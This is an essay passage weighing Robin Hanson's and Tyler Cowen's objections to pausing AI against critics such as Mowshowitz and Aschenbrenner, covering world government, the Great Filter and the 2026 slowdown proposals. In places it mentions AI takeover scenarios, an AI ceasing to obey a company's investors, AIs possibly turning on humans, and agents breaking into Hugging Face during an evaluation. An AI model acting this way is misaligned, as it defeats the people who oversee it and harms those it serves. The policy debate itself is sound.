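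In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that bad government used to protect people from this, because most governments were too incompetent to run much of life and left it to competition. Exceptions such as ancient Egypt and China had large irrigation works that needed more coordination. A more competent form of government could replace competition in many more areas. Societies with maladaptive goals would then decline faster, while those with adaptive goals could reverse their drift. Hanson expects this greater variety to help in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But that requires several societies, so that the successful ones can outlast the others, and a single world government would have only one set of goals.

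This is awkward for Hanson, because he invented futarchy, a form of government that he hopes will be far more competent. He discussed it in Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023). People vote on goals and agree on a measure of success, and betting markets choose the policies. For each proposal, traders bet on how high that measure will be if the government adopts the proposal and how high if it doesn't. If the markets forecast 103 with the proposal and 100 without it, the government adopts it. Bets about the option not taken are cancelled. People who know that a popular policy will fail can make money by betting against it, so the prices should reflect what they know. But the markets only determine how to reach the goal, so futarchy would pursue a foolish goal just as efficiently.

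In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that when he first imagined futarchy spreading around the world, he missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. Existing forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last. Futarchy might remove that obstacle. If it had a long-term goal that ruled out the collapse of civilization, it might get humanity to the stars. But if its goal were to preserve itself and please its residents in the meantime, it could suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction.

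Hanson's warning weakens the advice he gave in 2010. Better methods of government make a world government more likely to work, but they also make a bad one harder to remove. Anyone who follows that advice therefore needs a way to revise the government's goals as well as a good way to pursue them.

One reader saw a conflict between this fear and Hanson's calm about AI. If a competent government with bad goals could lead to extinction, the reader asked, why couldn't a superintelligent AI with bad goals, which would probably also govern itself very effectively? Hanson answered that he sees many risks that all our descendants pose, but few that are special to AI or especially large with it.

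The distinction makes Hanson's position consistent, because human descendants could also acquire strange values and great power, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is small. A risk that any descendants would pose over thousands of years is more urgent if AI could bring it within decades. The reader's comparison also supports one of the steps Yudkowsky asked Caplan to address, since Hanson now accepts that great competence makes bad goals more dangerous.

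### The Great Filter and the ban on leaving

The largest harm on Hanson's list is a government that keeps humanity on Earth forever. His argument begins with the question of why the universe appears dead, which he raised in *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998). If dead matter often developed into civilizations that spread across space, we should see signs of them. Something must therefore stop nearly all dead matter from doing so, and Hanson calls it the Great Filter. The filter may lie behind us, for example if life almost never begins, or some of it may lie ahead.

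Even a small part of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) starts from more than 10²⁰ old stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so each star's chance of producing one must be around one in 10²⁰ or less. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is still to come, humanity's chance of spreading is at most about one in 10², or 1%. The same evidence also fits a filter that is entirely in the past, so it doesn't show that a tenth lies ahead.

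In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson guesses that a substantial part of the filter lies ahead, and that it is mainly the risk of a stable, restrictive world government. He considers four possible futures. In the one he hopes for, fairly free expeditions settle other stars and produce enough different cultures to restart healthy competition. In the second, a catastrophe is so severe that no civilization returns in the half a billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. He thinks this is hard to achieve, and says a full nuclear war today would not do it. In the third, which he finds unlikely, Earth's government lets settlers leave but controls them permanently. The remaining possibility is a government that becomes steadily more entrenched and lets nobody leave. Once there was nothing left to invent, it would not need to be flexible, only to keep its capacities and its control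 of Earth.

A world government would also have a motive to restrict space settlement. Hanson concedes that free settlers could have strange and powerful descendants who return to contest control of Earth. A government founded on Bostrom's reasoning would find this especially alarming, because a distant colony would be even harder to inspect than an uncooperative country on Earth.

Hanson's readers doubted that such a government could be so stable. One pointed out that ancient Egypt lasted only three or four thousand years. Another noted that Hanson expects cultures without rivals to drift, yet assumes this one would keep the same policy for half a billion years. Hanson replied that a stable government of this kind might appear only after many civilizations had risen and fallen. Suppose each civilization has a chance g of producing a permanent government and a chance s of sending out free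 settlers, and otherwise falls and is replaced by another. Then a permanent government comes before free settlers with probability g / (g + s), which is two in three if g is twice s. Hanson doesn't estimate either number, so his claim that government is the main obstacle remains a guess.

Low demand for space travel could also keep humanity from reaching other stars, even if no government forbids it. A reader of *Our Likely Future Filter* doubted that anyone would pay for a slow and dangerous trip to another star when people haven't settled the deep ocean.

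A population of eight billion, with each person living 80 years, would amount to 50 quadrillion lives over half a billion years, and those lives need not be miserable in Hanson's scenario. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering and early death should therefore fear this future much less than Caplan's totalitarian state. It counts as an existential catastrophe only if most of what humanity could achieve depends on settling other stars. The filter argument can't establish that, because it is a judgement about values.

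### Competition can also take people where they don't want to go

Hanson values competition because it removes what doesn't work. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that competition may favor things that nobody wants. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people. They therefore tended to win fights over territory, leaving hunter-gatherers to move, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this if they could have decided together.

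Something similar could happen again. If digital minds could copy and modify themselves, competition might favour those most devoted to work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it didn't help them compete. Among settlers spreading through space, those who used resources for anything except reproducing and claiming more territory might gradually lose out. This second case comes from Hanson's early work, and the free settlement he now hopes for could lead to it.

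Assadi and Hanson largely agree that selection is weak now. Assadi thinks this is because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too fast for any set of customs to win out. Hanson sees this weakness as a culture losing its ability to last, while Assadi thinks it lets people act on values that competition would otherwise punish.

A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that nobody wants but that outcompete the alternatives. Strong cooperation between independent states could also prevent it, as could technology that made defence so easy that groups could safely ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that they are all missing. Suppose someone thought there was a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong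 cooperation in that case, and a 70% chance of no defensive advantage if both were missing. They would put the probability of an evolutionary future at 29% or more, assuming humanity avoids extinction.

Assadi doesn't recommend building a world government. He cites Caplan's warning about global tyranny and Hanson's about decay, and suggests that cooperation between states may be more promising. He also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. But he insists that success in competition is different from moral worth and an imperfect guide to it.

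A defender of Hanson could reply that values that don't help a society survive will eventually disappear along with the society. That is a good reason to keep some competition, but not to allow every kind. When countries agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they gave up one way of competing and kept nearly all the others.

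## Hanson and Cowen against pausing AI

In March 2023, hundreds of people in the technology industry, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. If the main developers refused a public and verifiable pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, objected that this condition requires nearly perfect foresight. A pause that ends only when people feel confident could also last much longer than six months.

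### Hanson: wait until something goes wrong

Hanson had argued against early action before the letter appeared. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he assumes that AI will spread as energy and transport technologies did, with many suppliers selling systems of similar ability that improve gradually, and that people will fix most problems as they appear. He argues that a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars. If an AI running a whole company stopped obeying the investors, that would resemble a coup by human managers, which existing safeguards usually prevent. Hanson would rely on liability insurance where a runaway system could hurt bystanders.

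Insurance can cover a crashed car, but not a disaster that no insurer could pay for or that leaves nobody to make a claim. So Hanson's argument depends on such disasters being very unlikely. He also applies the comparison to armies, but a country has good reason to care who controls its neighbour's army.

Hanson thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely because it requires many things to happen together. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one system rapidly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. Hanson replies that breakthroughs are common in narrow fields but average out to smooth progress across broad ones. In 2023 he added that the system would have to improve itself, excel in nearly every important area, manage enormous internal coordination problems and pursue hidden plans of its own.

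If a takeover needs five independent conditions and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is only 3%. At 80% each, it is 33%. The conditions also aren't independent, since companies are trying to build systems that are broadly capable and can carry out plans. A reader of another Hanson essay, *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), pointed out that many people who fear AI expect gradual progress anyway. Hanson's argument does little to rule out a slow loss of control.

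He also doubts that anyone can design good safeguards so early. In a 2023 article for the magazine *Reason*, which Bailey quotes, he asked why people should design new controls before they know how future AIs will fail. He had argued more generally in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that resources saved now will fund more work later, so early work needs a special justification. His objection is a good one to detailed rules but a weaker one to testing, because testers are trying to find out how the systems fail.

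Hanson's forecasts used to suggest that little would be lost by waiting to address AI risks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 prediction that the world economy would enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He expected the transition to last roughly a decade, which he thought was long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. But he based the forecast on only three earlier transitions: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

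Hanson described his current view in a 2026 Info-Tech interview, *Robin Hanson*. He said that excitement about AI has surged about every 30 years and that this surge is probably not the last. He bets that the software industry will triple and that the effect on the economy will be about as large as the internet's, or a bit larger. He allows some chance that the present boom will go much further, and he wants to set up insurance as soon as possible against losing a job to a robot.

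He also said that little was going wrong with AI, and that regulation has worked best when people have repeatedly seen a specific thing go wrong. A concrete failure of the kind he wanted to wait for happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Descendants and permanent bans

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of change. People have had similar worries about immigrants, rebellious young people and genetic engineering, and he argues that anyone who fears change should try to slow all change. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he writes that this could lead people to stop changing altogether or to create "central powers sufficient to control change worldwide".

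In *This Time Is Always Different*, which he had posted by mid-July 2026, Hanson calls AIs our descendants because developers train them on human writing, so they inherit human values. He thinks we should indulge them as we do other descendants, and expect them to disagree with us and win conflicts with us. He admits that they might kill their ancestors but says this is "hardly something to expect".

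A risk can be well below 50% and still be far too high to accept. One reader of the post, who also sees AIs as descendants, noted that parents don't let children drive until they are mature enough to do it safely. In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson suggested that shared institutions could protect people. He argued that most of us don't rob retirees partly because we would wonder who would be robbed next, and that AIs that shared our laws and financial system would have the same reason to leave human property alone. But this protects people only while the AIs have more to lose than to gain from breaking those institutions.

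Hanson's main argument against a pause is that, historically, societies that block big changes have done badly on average and have typically blocked them indefinitely. He knows of no committee that has held back a change until it looked good and then allowed it. His favourite example is nuclear power, which regulation has kept far below its potential. One reader replied that the United States, China and France each run dozens of reactors, so they have restricted the technology rather than blocked it.

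His claim about committees has at least one counterexample. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. That pause was much easier than an AI pause would be, because few laboratories could do the work and little money depended on it.

Another reader pointed out that Hanson's evidence comes from particular regions that paused while others carried on. Under a global pause, no region would fall behind its neighbours, so the harm might be smaller than his examples suggest. But a mistaken pause would be harder to end, because no region could show the others what they were missing.

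Hanson also rejects the idea that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies a large delay. In 2023 he wrote that this reasoning assumes humanity will make the same total progress, only more slowly. He worries that progress is fragile and that fear-driven regulation could stop it. AI might also address another of his concerns, the falling human population. He told Info-Tech that AIs would make up for the decline if they could multiply freely.

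### Cowen: nobody can foresee where AI leads

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, first published on 27 March 2023, Cowen (2023) also appeals to history, but he draws a different lesson from it, that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a major technology. Nobody foresaw that the printing press would make the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press.

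He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario is quite unlikely. He distrusts long arguments that end in doom, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how all its parts will keep working together. He says people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate. He still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

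Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered the essay line by line. He agreed that nearly all past technologies had turned out well, including many that governments suppressed. But he argued that people directed those tools, whereas AI could become more intelligent than people and pursue its own goals. He also thought that rough predictions are often possible. For example, someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen that industrial powers would dominate the others, even without knowing how they would do it.

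The dispute is partly about how to count possibilities. If there are 1,000 equally likely futures and people lose control in 200 of them, the total risk is 20%, even though each future has only a 0.1% chance. Cowen can correctly reply that nobody knows whether the right number is 200 or two, but that gives him no reason to assume the number is small.

Cowen's warning about vivid arguments is still useful, but it applies equally to arguments that a pause leads to world government and then to permanent tyranny.

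In a column that ran in the Star Tribune, Cowen asked whose judgement to trust on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google and was warning about the technology. Cowen didn't question Hinton's expertise in computing, but argued that AI's broader effects belong to social science. He asked who was an expert on how multiple AI systems might check and balance one another, as human institutions do. He also complained that he had heard no systematic comparison of costs and benefits, including AI's potential to cure diseases or deflect an asteroid.

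Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, replied that Cowen had been wrong about predictability before. When Karnofsky said in 2022 that human-level AI might come soon, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Aschenbrenner argued that the people who had correctly predicted rapid progress were the same people who worried about controlling AI. He named leaders of OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI researchers.

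Aschenbrenner chose his examples and didn't count the people who foresaw the progress but weren't worried. Being right about what AI can do doesn't make someone an expert on society. But whether engineers can reliably control AI systems is a technical question, and the people building them know more about it than economists do. Aschenbrenner's point has become stronger since then. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

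Cowen has more recently challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Markets are a poor test of extinction risk in any case, because AI companies could prosper until the disaster and nobody could collect on the bet afterwards.

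### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answers that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so people face radical uncertainty whatever they do and might as well get the benefits of AI in return. Mowshowitz replies that even if everyone must eventually board some plane, they should work on its safety first.

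Uncertainty is a good reason to wait if the decision to go ahead is irreversible, the decision to wait can be reversed, and waiting will teach us something. Extinction is irreversible. But Hanson doubts that a pause could be reversed, because bans tend to last. He also doubts that it would teach us much, because most of what we know about AI comes from using it. In 2023, Aschenbrenner also thought a six-month pause would achieve little. He expected companies to use the time to prepare larger training runs, and he thought too few people were working on alignment to make much progress.

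Cowen's recent forecasts make it possible to estimate what a short delay would cost. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he expects government and other slow sectors to hold AI back. According to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a summary of one of his talks, he thinks AI will raise annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, which is a surprisingly definite forecast given that he recommended radical agnosticism.

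If a six-month pause delayed that extra growth by six months, output would be about 0.25% lower from then on. Even if extinction were no worse than the loss of all future output, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. But if the pause lasted a century, output at the end would be about 39% lower. If a six-month pause had even a 10% chance of turning into one that lasted a century, the expected loss by then would be about 4% of output. Hanson's claim that pauses don't end therefore matters far more than the output lost in a six-month pause.

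The calculation leaves out rival countries and any lives that AI could save. It also assumes Cowen's modest growth figure. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. If the comparison is right, a delay would reduce growth much more. But a technology powerful enough to drive nearly all growth would probably be more dangerous too.

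### China and the power to enforce a pause

Cowen's other main objection is that a pause would help China. He hopes that AI will prolong American dominance, and he doesn't want to wait for a "more Chinese version" of the alignment problem. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement, since countries can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the United States must stay ahead. He argues that disarmament is unstable when a cheater can catch up quickly, and that better chips and algorithms make it easier every year to build a powerful model. But he doesn't think stopping and rushing are the only options. He proposed independent tests before companies release powerful models and a huge programme of alignment research, and he thought a later pause might be useful if there were evidence of imminent catastrophe.

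The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about an agreement. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he suggests that countries could verify one with chips that report their location, physical inspections or matched cuts in computing power. He also warns that if the United States came close to neutralizing China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to attack first. Cowen doesn't account for this risk of racing in his essay.

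Even without an agreement, the argument about China depends on the probabilities. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if an American company leads and 15% if a Chinese one does. Suppose also that a pause cuts the American risk to 8% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 40%. The overall risk falls from 11% to 10.8%, so the pause makes almost no difference. A pause would look better if the two countries were equally safe, and worse if Chinese leadership also made lasting tyranny more likely.

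Hanson isn't persuaded by the argument. He told Info-Tech that China is not very different from the West culturally, and that he wouldn't take big risks to make sure either side won. He expects competition to spread the technology so widely that nobody wins.

Cowen thinks worldwide cooperation is unavailable, and he is less optimistic than AI's critics about what regulation can accomplish. He does not argue in either the essay or the column that global control would be more dangerous than AI. If inspectors could reliably verify a pause in both countries, his objection about China would be much weaker, but his concern about lost benefits would remain.

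Hanson comes closer to the stronger claim. In *This Time Is Always Different* he writes that the powers a committee would need to enforce a global pause "seem scary huge", which fits his fear of a restrictive world government. In September 2023, two other critics explicitly linked a pause to tyranny. The AI researcher Nora Belrose worried about the power needed to enforce one worldwide, and Matthew Barnett, who had bet against Caplan on the economics exams, warned about a pause that never ends.

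A pause would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, after ten years it would be about a thousandth of the original amount. Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would eventually have to watch thousands of ordinary ones, and perhaps private computers too. Restrictions on chips and research could slow this, but they would require more control. The danger of totalitarianism is therefore much greater with an open-ended pause than with a six-month one. Even so, Caplan's 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism would apply only if the pause led to something like a single world state.

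### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The debate changed when people inside the AI companies began asking for restraint. On 28 July 2026, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt. *FP Week in Review 43*, a newsletter, expressed doubt that a slowdown would follow, citing political polarization and competition with China, and said companies were unlikely to slow down on their own.

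In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). In November, he explained how in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

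The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's audits more than the 2023 letter. It avoids some of Hanson's objections, because people could keep using and studying existing models and each wait would end on a fixed date. If a lab would otherwise need six months to build each generation, the wait would lengthen that by a third to a half, or by less if the lab could do other work while waiting.

The power to block training is closer to what Hanson fears. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost when they block one. Hanson also told Info-Tech that large companies often welcome regulation because it raises costs for smaller rivals. Officials would find it harder to make a temporary block permanent if they had to publish new evidence of danger to keep it from expiring.
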